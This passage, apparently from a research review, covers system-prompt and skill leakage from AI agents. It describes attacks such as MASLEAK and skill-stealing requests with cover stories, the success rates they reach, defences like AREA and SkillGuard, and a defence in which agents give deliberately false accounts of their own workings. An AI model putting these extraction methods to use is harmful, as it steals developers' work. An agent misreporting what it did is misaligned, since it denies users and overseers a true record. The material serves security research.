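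Softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. If the defensive text has a score of 2 and the attacker's query has a score of 4, the results are about 7.4 and 54.6, which add up to 62. The defensive text therefore gets 12% of the weight and the query gets 88%. The query gets more than seven times the weight with only twice the score. A real model does this for every token in its input, many times in parallel in each layer.

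Yang and colleagues combined 10 system prompts, 200 attack queries and 100 defensive instructions into 200,000 cases per model. In each case they measured how the model's attention was divided between the defensive text and the query. The defensive text tended to get a smaller share when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The researchers call this attention drift, although the difference is already present at the first word of the reply.

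They also traced where the imbalance arises. The two groups of tokens start out about equal, a clear gap opens when the model calculates the scores, and softmax widens it. They attribute this to the model preparing a response to the user, so that the user's words match what it is about to write better than a standing instruction about secrecy does.

The measured gap in scores is much smaller than the one in the invented example. Most tokens in both groups have negative scores and contribute little. In successful attacks on Llama-3.1, the tokens with non-negative scores averaged 0.727 in the query and 0.631 in the defensive text, and the query had a slightly larger share of them. For two texts of equal length, Yang and colleagues' approximate formula turns these figures into an attention split of about 54% to 46% in the query's favour. The Mistral figures give about 62% to 38%. The real imbalance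 may be larger, because averages can hide a few tokens with very high scores, which matter most after softmax. Still, the averages alone don't explain why the defensive text would lose most of its influence.

The comparison of successful and failed attacks shows only a correlation. A model about to comply with a query will draw on the query's words whatever made it comply, so low attention to the defence could be a symptom of compliance rather than its cause. The main measurements also come from the model's last layer, and by then information from the defensive text may have spread to other tokens. Yang and colleagues call drift a "root cause" in some places and "closely associated" with successful attacks in others, and this part of the evidence fits the weaker wording better.

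### Training the model's attention back

Changing the attention and seeing whether leakage changes too would be stronger evidence. The team's own defence, Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA), comes close to doing this.

AREA leaves the system prompt as it is. After it come a defensive instruction containing a fixed refusal sentence, then eight trained vectors, then the user's message. Training changes only the eight vectors, and it minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

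- The attention penalty applies to harmless questions. It is high when the first word of the reply draws more on the user's message than on the defensive instruction. In the 12% and 88% example it would be the natural logarithm of 88/12, or about 2, and it falls to zero when the two shares are equal. Using harmless questions keeps the vectors from merely learning to recognise particular attacks.
- The refusal penalty applies to attack queries, and is high when the model is unlikely to produce the fixed refusal sentence.
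- The usability penalty applies to harmless questions again. It grows as the model's probabilities for each next word move away from those of the undefended application.

The weights are 1, 0.5 and 1. Training needs only 200 questions from TruthfulQA and 20 attack queries. The table below compares the results on Llama-3.1 with the alternatives. Its last column is the harmonic mean of secrecy and usability, each rescaled from 0 to 1.

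| Defence | Leakage | Similarity in meaning | Usefulness | Match with undefended replies | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction alone | 6.14 | 0.68 | 7.64 | 7.32 | 0.49 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 0.16 | 5.34 | 5.16 | 0.62 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.36 | 5.58 | 0.60 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 0.13 | 7.13 | 6.87 | 0.77 |

AREA gives up a little secrecy but keeps most of the usability. It also had the best combined score on the other two models, 0.67 on each, though SysVec leaked less on both. The combined score weights secrecy and usability equally, so a developer who cared mainly about secrecy could reasonably choose SysVec.

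The advantage held on larger models, up to 72 billion weights. Yang and colleagues also built three working agents on a 30-billion-weight model: one with a persona, one with a long list of rules, and one that searched a knowledge base. PromptObfuscation preserved only the first agent's behaviour. AREA kept all three close to their undefended behaviour, which matters more for an agent like the travel planner, whose prompt is mostly rules.

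Leakage rose when the researchers left the attention penalty out of training and fell when they gave it more weight. Random vectors in the same position had almost no effect. So attention probably plays some causal part. But leaving out the refusal penalty weakened the defence slightly more, and training can change parts of the model's calculations other than attention. Yang and colleagues don't report a test that altered only the attention weights, which would separate these effects.

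### Attackers who know about the defence

Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against attacks tailored to it. Queries written to exploit its likely weak points reached a leakage score of at most 1.34. An attacker who had the model's weights, and so could calculate which added text would work best, reached 2.39, compared with 8.02 on the undefended model.

A more persistent attacker did better. The researchers had a language model rewrite its attack queries over 100 rounds, with five queries per round. Leakage rose slowly when the model could judge its progress only from the visible replies. The researchers then used the real prompt to pick out the most revealing of those same replies. By round 90, their similarity in meaning to the prompt had reached about 0.67, close to the level in the main trial when a defensive instruction was the only protection.

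A real attacker couldn't pick out the revealing reply that way, but would still have it among the hundreds collected. Most of what leaked was paraphrase or summary. That helps a developer whose prompt contains a password, since a paraphrased password is useless, but it does little for a developer whose product is the rules in the prompt. Training with about half the usual weight on usability restored much of the protection.

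AREA's fixed refusal might also reveal whether a guess is right, which is the problem Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to avoid. It may reveal less, though, because the refusal depends mainly on the kind of question asked. Yang and colleagues don't test this.

### Who can install these defences

Training AREA's vectors requires the model's weights, which are needed to calculate how small changes to the vectors affect the model's output. AREA also requires inserting the vectors where the platform normally puts text. OpenAI can do both for the GPT Store. The two-person firm behind the planner can do neither, because it can only choose a model from a menu and type into a text box. A small host that rents its model through an API usually can't do either. PromptObfuscation and SysVec require the same access. PromptKeeper needs the probability of every word in a reply, which commercial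 APIs often don't provide in full.

Training took about nine minutes per prompt on one NVIDIA H200 chip, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation and SysVec. At nine minutes each, a store with 100,000 applications would need about 15,000 chip-hours, and would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model. Yang and colleagues suggest looking for vectors that work across many prompts, which would greatly reduce the computation needed.

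The software for the three agents accepts only text, so the researchers converted the trained vectors into ordinary tokens, and the defence still worked. A developer whose platform runs an open-weight model could perhaps train the defence on a private copy and paste the resulting tokens into the platform's text box. The researchers didn't try this on a commercial platform, where the store's own wording and filters might interfere.

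*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a defence that reads each message before it reaches the model and doesn't need access to the weights, the system prompt or the replies. One classifier looks for open attempts to extract the prompt. Another compares the messages in a session, because an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request leaves a recognisable cluster of similar messages. Two automated attack programs that adapted to AdvGuard's responses extracted exact copies of the prompt in no more than 1% of cases and partial copies in 1% to 9%.

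AdvGuard also blocked up to 3.4% of harmless messages in the tests, which the operator of a booking site would notice. It isn't designed to catch an attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts. It has to run between the user and the model. A firm with its own website can set this up, but one that publishes only through a store would need the store to do so.

### Treating the prompt as public

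Developers can instead assume that the prompt will leak. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells them not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Passwords and keys belong in systems that the model can't read directly. Ordinary software should decide who may do what, because its decisions are predictable and can be audited. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the permissions its task needs.

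One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the model enforces the limit, an attacker who learns it can try to talk the model out of it, but knowing the limit doesn't help if the bank's payment software enforces it.

OWASP (2026) extended the advice in its August edition. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, explains that the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and covers everything the model receives that the user can't see, including tool definitions and retrieved documents. Developers should assume that all of it "is discoverable". That assumption is supported by the headline result of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a capture-the-flag study, in which the attacker tries to obtain a hidden secret.

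This advice also covers leaks that don't involve the model. In July 2026, OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026) recorded a flaw in a program for hosting chat models. The server sent the administrator's system prompts to the browser of any ordinary user who logged in. AREA, PromptKeeper and AdvGuard would not have helped, but keeping credentials out of the prompts would have limited the damage.

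OWASP's advice protects keys, accounts and other people's data well, but it does much less for the prompt's commercial value. A developer who can cancel a leaked key has no similar way to take back two pages of good travel rules once a competitor has them. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) relays an early argument that developers shouldn't treat system prompts as intellectual property, because models expose them so readily. That is sound security advice, but a firm whose main asset is its prompt would have little left to sell.

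Such a firm can move some of its knowledge out of the model's reach. The planner's twelve-minute rule could run inside the timetable search, on the firm's own server, so the model receives only connections that satisfy it. The walking times could stay there too. Rules that call for judgement, such as how to weigh a tight change against a long wait, are harder to move because the model has to apply them.

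Rules that never enter the prompt still affect the answers. OWASP warns that attackers can work out many of an application's restrictions just by using it. For example, a competitor who asks the planner for enough routes will notice that it never offers an eleven-minute change. Jiang and colleagues tested their defence against a method that reconstructs prompts from replies to ordinary questions. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that replies can carry statistical traces of hidden material even when the model never quotes it.

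## Multi-agent applications that show only their final answer

A developer can also hide a rule from outsiders by giving it to an agent whose output they never see. Suppose the two-person firm rebuilds its travel planner as four agents in a row. The first turns the customer's question into a search, the second looks up timetables, the third checks every change against the walking times, and the fourth writes the reply. The third agent now applies the twelve-minute rule. Customers can send text only to the first agent and read text only from the last.

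Wang and colleagues consider this arrangement typical of commercial products. In the applications they looked at, each agent also received only the output of the agents directly before it and couldn't read any other agent's configuration. The planner's reply writer would get a list of approved connections without the rules that produced it. Prompt leaking on single applications works roughly by getting the application to recite its whole input. An outsider who did this to the reply writer would get only one of the four system prompts.

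Wang and colleagues built an attack called MASLEAK to extract information that these applications don't show. They released it in May 2025, and it later appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium. The attacker's request passes from agent to agent, somewhat like a computer worm spreading between machines, and the information it collects appears in the final answer. The attacker needs only the public interface and a general idea of what the application is for.

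### The five things at stake

Someone who wants to copy a multi-agent application needs more than its prompts. Wang and colleagues count five targets:

- System prompts, one for each agent.
- Task instructions, which tell an agent how to carry out its step. The checker's would explain how to compare a change with the walking times and what to do with one that is too tight.
- Tools and their definitions.
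- The number of agents.
- The topology, meaning which agents receive which other agents' output. On paper it is a set of points joined by arrows, with each arrow running from sender to receiver.

The planner's topology is a chain. In a star, one central agent connects to all the others. In a tree, the connections branch, and in a complete topology, every pair of agents is connected. Topology matters because a badly arranged group of agents can do worse than a single agent.

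The list leaves out knowledge files, such as the planner's spreadsheet. It also leaves out skills, which *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a separate target.

### Why a longer chain helps the developer

For the attack to work, the request has to reach the agent that holds the information, the agent has to reveal it, and the revealed text has to survive every later agent and appear in the final answer. Wang and colleagues write the chance of success as a product:

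P(success) = P(reach) × P(reveal) × P(survive)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. In a single-agent application, only P(reveal) matters, because the attacker writes to the agent and reads its reply directly.

Suppose each agent in the planner passes the request on intact 95% of the time. Two agents come before the checker, so the request reaches it intact with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If the checker then reveals its rules 95% of the time, and the reply writer leaves them in the answer 90% of the time, the probability that the rules appear in the final answer is about 0.77.

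| Version of the planner | Reach | Reveal | Survive | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Four more agents ahead of the checker | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Four agents, with a strict format for the answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Doubling the number of agents lowers the attacker's chances only modestly, while a strict output format lowers them much more. If the last agent may return only times, stations and a price, its answer has almost no room for the checker's rules, and the other two factors can't make up for that.

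The attacker can also try again. At a success rate of 0.77, two independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. At 0.04, ten attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time if they were independent, but they wouldn't really be. If ordinary software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the form, later attempts fail for the same reason as the first.

The main results give only the combined outcome, so they don't show how large each factor is in practice. One test bears on whether revealed text survives. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the request meant to preserve it, every score fell below 0.35.

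### The synthetic applications

No public collection of multi-agent applications was large enough for the experiment, so the team generated 810 applications covering 30 tasks in software, finance and medicine. Each has three to six agents in a linear, star, tree, complete or random topology, and the agents use 21 common tools. The team ran the applications on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B.

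MASLEAK needed fewer than ten queries per application on average and nearly always finished within 11 seconds. The attacker compares the answers to several queries and keeps only the details that recur, which filters out much of the hallucinated content.

Each score below has a maximum of 1. Missing real agents or reporting agents that don't exist lowers the score for the number of agents. The topology score depends on how many changes it would take to turn the recovered diagram into the real one.

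| What the attacker recovered | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, similarity in meaning | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| System prompts, word for word | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Task instructions, similarity in meaning | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Task instructions, word for word | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tools | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
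| Number of agents | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Topology | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Wang and colleagues summarize these results as an average success rate of 87% for prompts and instructions, and 92% in most cases for architecture. The 87% matches the average of GPT-4o's two similarity scores, so it measures similarity rather than exact copying, and only for the most vulnerable of the four models. The 92% falls between the scores for the number of agents and those for topology. With so few agents in an application, the topology score can be fairly high even if a couple of the arrows between them are misplaced.

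Still, the share of GPT-4o agents whose text was extracted may be close to 87%. The average similarity for system prompts rose from 0.85 across all attempts to 0.99 among successful extractions, so most of the loss came from attempts that returned nothing useful. If those attempts scored about zero, the averages imply that between 78% and 91% of extractions on GPT-4o succeeded, depending on the text score used.

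Four older attacks, adapted to applications with several agents, did very badly. On a subset of the applications running GPT-4o-mini, their overall scores, which average all seven measures, ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, while MASLEAK scored 0.74. Splitting an application into several agents seems to stop an attacker who knows only the older methods.

The overall score depended heavily on topology. On GPT-4o, it averaged 0.92 for chains and 0.89 for complete topologies, but only about 0.70 for trees and random arrangements. A chain gives the request a single clear route. In a complete topology there are many routes, so another agent may still pass the text on if one drops it. Scores also fell gradually as the number of agents rose from three to six, as the formula predicts.

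### The tests on CrewAI and Coze

The team then attacked 20 applications outside the synthetic set. Ten were published examples built with CrewAI, a framework for multi-agent applications, and the researchers installed these on their own machines. The other ten ran on Coze. Coze hides its applications' configurations, so the team could not check its results against existing applications. Instead, it recruited PhD students to design new ones and published them on Coze. One passage mentions three Coze applications, but the results list ten.

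The attack's overall score averaged 0.79 on CrewAI and 0.81 on Coze, and it almost always got the number of agents and the topology right. It recovered about 63% of system prompts word for word on CrewAI and 62% on Coze. Results varied widely by application. The attack recovered everything from a financial goal manager on Coze but scored only 0.23 on a screenplay writer on CrewAI and 0.47 on a symptom logger on Coze. Perhaps the screenplay writer's last agent turns whatever it receives into a script, so the leaked information would be unlikely to survive, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the result.

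The researchers deployed all 20 applications themselves. This was the responsible way to run the test, and the Coze part shows that the platform's defences at the time didn't stop the attack. But the study didn't test anyone else's commercial products. A firm that has already dealt with copycats may have written more unusual prompts, added its own filters or put ordinary software between its agents.

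The synthetic applications have a similar weakness. A language model wrote their configurations, and all the agents in an application ran on the same model. A request that works on one agent will probably work on the next, which raises P(reach) and P(survive). A request might be less likely to get through a product that mixes models from different companies.

### Newer models and other arrangements

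The four models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o easier to exploit than GPT-4o-mini and took this as a sign that more capable models are generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Later work doesn't settle whether more capable models are still more vulnerable.

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts MASLEAK to a film recommender in which agents represent viewers and films. After each interaction, the model rewrites the agents' memory as a summary. The researchers changed the summarising instructions so that the model would preserve the blocks of revealed text. Ordinary summarising would presumably have removed much of this text, so keeping it intact may be harder in real applications than in the original MASLEAK test.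 The researchers also found newer models harder to attack, but showed this for an attack that spreads false information, not for MASLEAK.

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats reaching an agent and getting it to reveal its prompt as separate problems. It tests applications in which a coordinator passes each question to one of several specialist agents, often after rewriting it. The specialist's answer goes back to the user, so a leaked prompt doesn't have to survive processing by other agents. The researchers trained two small models to write the attacks, using a practice system whose internal messages they could see, and then tested the models with only black-box access. Some of the researchers work at ByteDance, which runs Coze.

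The researchers' requests reached the intended specialist at least 98% of the time and obtained its system prompt in 62% to 89% of cases, depending on the specialist's job. The best older attack reached the intended specialist in 52% to 73% of cases and obtained the prompt in 14% to 28%. When the researchers switched the application to four other models, their requests still reached the specialist about 99% of the time but obtained the prompt in only 48% to 64% of cases. The coordinator therefore offered almost no protection in this arrangement, and the outcome depended mainly on the specialist's model. However, the models were all small, and GPT-4o had written the prompts.

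*Agent Harness Distillation* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu, provides the best evidence on current products. It studied Claude Code, Hermes and Oh-My-Pi, agent programs that people run on their own computers. These programs set up helper agents as a task requires, so there is no fixed topology to steal. The study used two 2026 models, GPT-5.6-terra and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the simulated attacker saw only final answers.

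On average, 83% of the details the attacker recovered matched the program's own logs, but only 48% matched how the program handled the same task when it wasn't under attack. The attack causes the program to create extra helpers and call extra tools, so some of the recovered details describe its behavior under attack.

Cui and colleagues also placed descriptions of these workflows in other models' input and tried to extract them. They recovered about 95% of the details from Kimi-K2.6 and about 34% from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the text was already in the model's input, this comes close to measuring P(reveal) alone. The difference suggests that a developer's choice of model now strongly affects how much can be extracted.

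These studies make it likely that many of today's multi-agent products leak something about how they work, but they don't justify applying the 87% figure to any particular product. An application that summarises heavily between steps and runs on a resistant model could leak far less, while one with a simple chain and a compliant model could leak more.

### Defences built for single agents

Wang and colleagues tried three defences that change the text an agent receives. One puts markers around the user's input to show that it is data, one repeats the agent's real task after the input, and one warns the agent that users may try to change its instructions. All three reduced leakage a little. Word-for-word recovery of system prompts fell from 62% to somewhat under 50%, while similarity in meaning fell from 0.76 to 0.66 at best. Explicitly instructing the agents to refuse such requests lowered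 the overall score from 0.74 to 0.70.

Two detectors were also tested. One checks whether an agent can still follow a simple test instruction, on the theory that a hijacked agent can't. It missed 82% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless cases. The other, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, missed 72% of attacks.

These methods protect the boundary between the user and the application. In MASLEAK, the checker receives the malicious text from the timetable agent, inside a message that otherwise looks like normal work, so markers around the customer's question don't help at that point.

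Cui and colleagues tested a different defense, in which a standing instruction has the agent answer questions about its workings with a plausible but false description and vary the description each time. The share of details the attacker got right fell from 83% to 48%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed the same. The effect was uneven, however, and the attacker still got 78% right for Hermes running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

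This defence can also keep information from a customer who has a good reason to ask what the agent did with a folder of files, because the agent can't reliably distinguish that customer from a competitor. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between confidentiality and auditing. OpenAI's Codex now encrypts the tasks that a main agent gives its helpers, which raises the same problem because the person running the program can no longer read those tasks in the local records.

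### Hiding the topology

Some newer defences protect only the connections between agents, partly because an attacker who knows this topology can tell which agents are worth attacking. *WebWeaver* (2026) points out that simple keyword filters can block attacks that ask agents to identify themselves. More recent attacks avoid such questions. One, called CIA, gets the application to include its agents' intermediate work in the answer, then infers the connections from similarities in content, since an agent that has read another's output tends to build on it.

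In *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose a defense called MIRAGE, which runs the task over the real topology but shows outsiders text that fits a false one. It paraphrases each agent's work to remove traces of real connections and adds material that implies invented ones. MIRAGE works only if it rewrites everything an outsider sees.

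*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the harder assumption that the attacker has obtained the real messages. Its defence adds fake connections that carry plausible but unimportant messages. This cut CIA's accuracy at identifying individual connections from over 0.87 to 0.62, and trying to filter out the fakes made the attacker's results worse. The defence preserved task accuracy in 16 of 18 settings, but the researchers couldn't rule out a drop of more than five percentage points in the other two. Three fake connections used about 1,000 extra tokens, which adds to the cost of running the application.

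Neither defence aims to hide the prompts. Illusion might make them easier to extract, because extra connections give a request more routes through the application, and MASLEAK did well in densely connected applications. Cheung and colleagues tested only whether the topology could be recovered.

### Controlling what each agent may receive

A more direct approach is to filter each message according to its recipient. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) presents RECONS, a filter that detects protected information in a message and disguises or removes it if the receiving agent isn't allowed to have it. Ogundoyin and Ikram designed it for users' personal data in ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

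Without a filter, protected data reached unauthorised recipients in 96.7% of measured cases. RECONS cut this to 29.25%. Removing every sensitive item did about as well, at 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of the information that agents were entitled to, while RECONS preserved 94.1%. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the detector failed to recognise the protected data.

In the planner, the same kind of filter would let the checker send approved connections to the reply writer but block anything resembling the checker's instructions. It would act on P(survive), which the single-agent defences largely don't affect. Leaked instructions might be easier to detect than personal data, because the firm has the exact text it wants to protect, although a good paraphrase could still get through. None of these studies tested such a filter against MASLEAK.

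The experiment also showed a drawback to dividing work among more agents. The two-agent version of each scenario had no additional agents to receive the data, but in larger arrangements, disclosure to the added agents was as high as 52.2%. A firm that splits its planner into four agents to protect its rules also adds three agents that could receive the customer's travel details.

For the twelve-minute rule, the firm could avoid the detection problem by letting the checker send only the ID numbers of acceptable connections. Ordinary software could then discard anything that isn't a number on the timetable agent's list. The reply writer would lose some useful detail, such as the checker's warning that a change is possible but involves a long staircase.

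## Copying a commercial agent's skills and working methods

The travel planner has a skill for wheelchair users. Suppose its main file explains how to check that a station's lifts work, how far ahead to book assistance, and when a longer route with fewer changes is better. A competitor who wants this skill could try to obtain the file, or could give the planner a few journeys to plan, watch how it plans them, and write a new file.

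Two experiments in 2026 tried these approaches through the ordinary customer interface. In the first, researchers asked agents for a skill file and often got it word for word. In the second, a weaker agent gained little from having the original agent's skill files, but it nearly matched the original after researchers rewrote its skills using a record of the original at work. Hiding this record from competitors would also hide it from customers, who need it to check what the agent did for them.

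### How an agent loads a skill

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a short description. The working instructions come next and set out the steps to follow, the output to produce and the checks to make before finishing.

The model's input always includes the names and descriptions of the agent's skills, but the agent opens a skill's full file only when a request seems to match the description. If a customer asks the planner for a route to Ghent, the agent has no reason to open the wheelchair file. If she adds that she uses a wheelchair, the model matches her request to the file's description, and the agent reads the whole file into the model's input. The model then follows the instructions, runs any scripts, reviews the intermediate results and writes its reply.

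Loading skill files on demand saves space, because an agent with fifty skills doesn't have to include all fifty sets of instructions in every conversation. It doesn't help keep those instructions secret, because an outsider's request can load a skill's full text into the model's input just before the model replies.

### Asking for the file

*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* measures how often direct requests get an agent to reveal a skill's contents. The researchers started with ten plain requests and wrote twelve versions of each, for a total of 120 prompts. Some versions added a cover story, such as a classroom exercise or a claim of authority. Some added worked examples or led the model through reasoning steps. The researchers tested the prompts on OpenCode, a coding agent with ten popular skills installed, running it in turn on five commercial models. They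 aimed to get the complete main file of one skill.

A recovery counted as exact if the reply contained the whole file, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. The plainest version recovered the file exactly in 48% of cases, and the best version, which used reasoning steps and no cover story, did so in 72%. Each figure covers 50 cases, with ten prompts on each of five models. To catch paraphrases, GPT-5.4 also judged how much of the file each reply revealed.

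| Model | Exact recovery, plainest request | Exact recovery, best strategy | Judged leakage, plainest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 80% | 99% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 40% | 30% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 80% | 69% |
| Average | 48% | 72% | 91% |

The strategy with the best average did worse than the plain request on two of the five models. The judge estimated that Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed 95% of the file when asked plainly, but only 42% when the request included an invented role, which may have made the request look more suspicious.

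These figures overstate the success rate of a single message, because the researchers sent each prompt up to three times and scored the best reply. The 48% figure is therefore the chance of success within three tries. If the tries were independent, a single try would succeed about 20% of the time with the plainest version and about 35% with the best.

A more serious concern is that the target may not have been realistic. It was find-skills, the most popular skill in the public directory skills.sh, where anyone can read its text. Having the original made scoring easy for the researchers. But a public file contains no instruction to keep it secret, and a model could reasonably treat a request to see it as harmless. The text may also have been in some of the models' training data. And because the skill is meant to answer questions about skills, a request for a skill's contents is close to its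 normal use.

When the study's researchers put a simple defensive instruction at the top of the skill file, exact recovery with the plainest request fell from 48% to 18%, but judged leakage fell only to 76%. A firm selling a proprietary skill would probably write at least that much, so 18% seems a better starting estimate of exact recovery than 48%, though it is still not reassuring.

Newer agents also reveal their skill files. In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked four systems for these files, including Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5. The extracted text closely matched the original instructions, and the agents passed as many tasks with the extracted files as with the originals. The skills came from a public benchmark, so the same doubt applies to this result.

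### What three defences stopped

The skill-stealing team tried a defence at each stage of a request.

The first is a detector, a language model that reads each incoming message and blocks extraction attempts. It caught all 120 attack prompts and let through all 120 harmless ones. But the attack prompts came from the team's own benchmark, which uses educational cover stories, and the detector's instructions list disguises to look for, including requests made for a class. Attacks with a different disguise would be a harder test. Even for prompts of the same kind, catching 120 out of 120 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%.

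The harmless prompts were also easy to classify, because GPT-5.4 wrote them to be plainly harmless. Real customers ask questions that are harder to classify. For example, a wheelchair user might well ask the planner exactly how it decided that a route was accessible.

SkillGuard-5, the second defence, is a block of text at the top of the skill file. It lists what the agent must protect and states that no user can override this rule. It defines paraphrases, translations and summaries as disclosure, provides a fixed refusal message, and describes the help the agent should still offer. With SkillGuard-5, exact copying fell to zero for every model and strategy.

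Paraphrased leakage fell much less. With the defence in place, the judge still put it at 67% on average for the plainest request, against 91% without the defence. On Kimi-k2.5, replies to that request scored about 96 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording. None counted as an exact recovery, because one small change anywhere in the file fails the exact test, but copies this close would still be useful to a competitor.

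SkillGuard-5 did better in a later test. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) made the same twelve kinds of request to agents that had it installed and ran on newer models such as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, and recovered nothing usable. Newer models may follow the instruction more strictly. They still leak without it, as Lyu and colleagues' requests to Codex on GPT-5.5 show.

The third defence is an output filter that blocks a reply if a judge model estimates that it reveals at least 60% of the skill, or if long runs of matching words cover at least 80% of the file. Exact copying again fell to zero, and judged leakage from the plainest request fell from 91% to 5%. The filter blocked no harmless replies. The drop to 5% is partly due to the filter using the same score to block replies that the evaluation uses to measure leakage.

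The researchers then asked the agent to translate or reword the skill, but their reported results are inconsistent. Their table shows the filter passing replies that the judge scored above 90%, although the filter's rule is to block anything scoring 60% or higher. It also shows a simple exact-match filter blocking reworded text, which such a filter couldn't do. Some of the column labels may be in the wrong order, in which case the output filter did well. The paper attributes the results to lenient thresholds, but those wouldn't explain the inconsistencies.

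### Why one success is enough

A vendor might feel safe with a defence that stops 95% of attempts. But an attacker can try again for the price of a message, and has to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5% and 50 tries, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| Success per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
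|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, so attackers have to vary their requests. The skill-stealing team's program does this by discarding any new prompt too similar to an earlier one.

The formula also suggests that a vendor gains more by limiting the number of tries than by lowering the success rate of each one. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% still leaves an attacker with a good chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. Suspending an account after ten suspicious requests works better, at least until the attacker opens more accounts. The detector's perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate of 2.5%, which would let at least one of 50 attack prompts through about 72% of the time.

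### The real skills in a weaker agent

A competitor who has an agent's skill files may still be unable to use them well. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, Codex, running on GPT-5.5 with its skills, passed 80.44% of the tasks. OpenHands, an open-source agent running on the much weaker open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, passed 30.64% with the same skills and 21.13% without any, so the real files raised its pass rate by less than ten percentage points. Lyu and colleagues call the difference between two agents with the same skills the skill execution gap.

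The gap arises because skill files leave out details that a weaker agent may need. In one of the tasks, the agent has to measure how closely two economic series move together. The skill's steps are to clean the data, adjust for inflation, take logarithms, remove the long-term trend and calculate the correlation. The source table gives the year only once and leaves it blank in the rows for later quarters. The stronger agent filled in the missing years, but the weaker one misaligned the two series and used the misaligned data in the rest of its calculations. The skill's author hadn't thought to mention the missing years, and a strong model didn't need that instruction.

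The 50-point gap is larger than a competitor should normally expect. Lyu and colleagues chose their 20 task types because the stronger agent passed the original version of each and the weaker one failed it with the same skills. A random selection would include tasks that both agents could do, or that neither could.

### Copying from the execution trace

Lyu and colleagues propose CapaTheft, a method that closes most of this gap. It assumes grey-box access, meaning that the attacker is a paying customer who can see the victim's execution trace. The attacker doesn't need the reasoning trace, which many providers hide.

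The attacker starts with skill files obtained by direct request and has the victim do one sample task successfully. A helper model, by default GPT-5.6-Sol, then works through three stages:

1. It turns the victim's execution trace into a general workflow. Particular file names and values become placeholders, each step gets a check, and the workflow notes which skill files apply to it.
2. The weaker agent attempts the same task five times. The helper compares these attempts with the victim's and looks for what the weaker agent left out or got wrong, ignoring differences that don't affect the result.
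3. The helper adds instructions on those points to the skill files, in steps small enough for the weaker model to follow.

The weaker agent tries again with the revised files, for up to five rounds. For the economics task, the new skill instructs it to carry the year labels down, confirm that each year has four quarters and check that the series line up before continuing. Its model, software and tools stay the same throughout.

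Lyu and colleagues made 30 versions of each type of task, using one for copying and the other 29 to test the finished skills. Across eight pairings of a stronger victim with a weaker copier, the copier passed between 70.77% and 83.72% of the tests. With Codex as the victim, copying raised Qwen's pass rate from 30.64% to 72.80%. The copier did better than its victim in five of the eight pairings. On average, copying the skills for one type of task took one request to the victim, an hour, and about $6 for the helper model.

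The 29 test versions follow the same workflow as the version used for copying, so the test shows that a competitor can copy one kind of job at a time. Copying a whole product would mean repeating the process for every kind of job the product does, which isn't much of an obstacle at an hour and a few dollars each.

The helper is itself a strong model and might have produced the improvement, so Lyu and colleagues ran an attribution test on five types of task that the helper couldn't reliably do alone.

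| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
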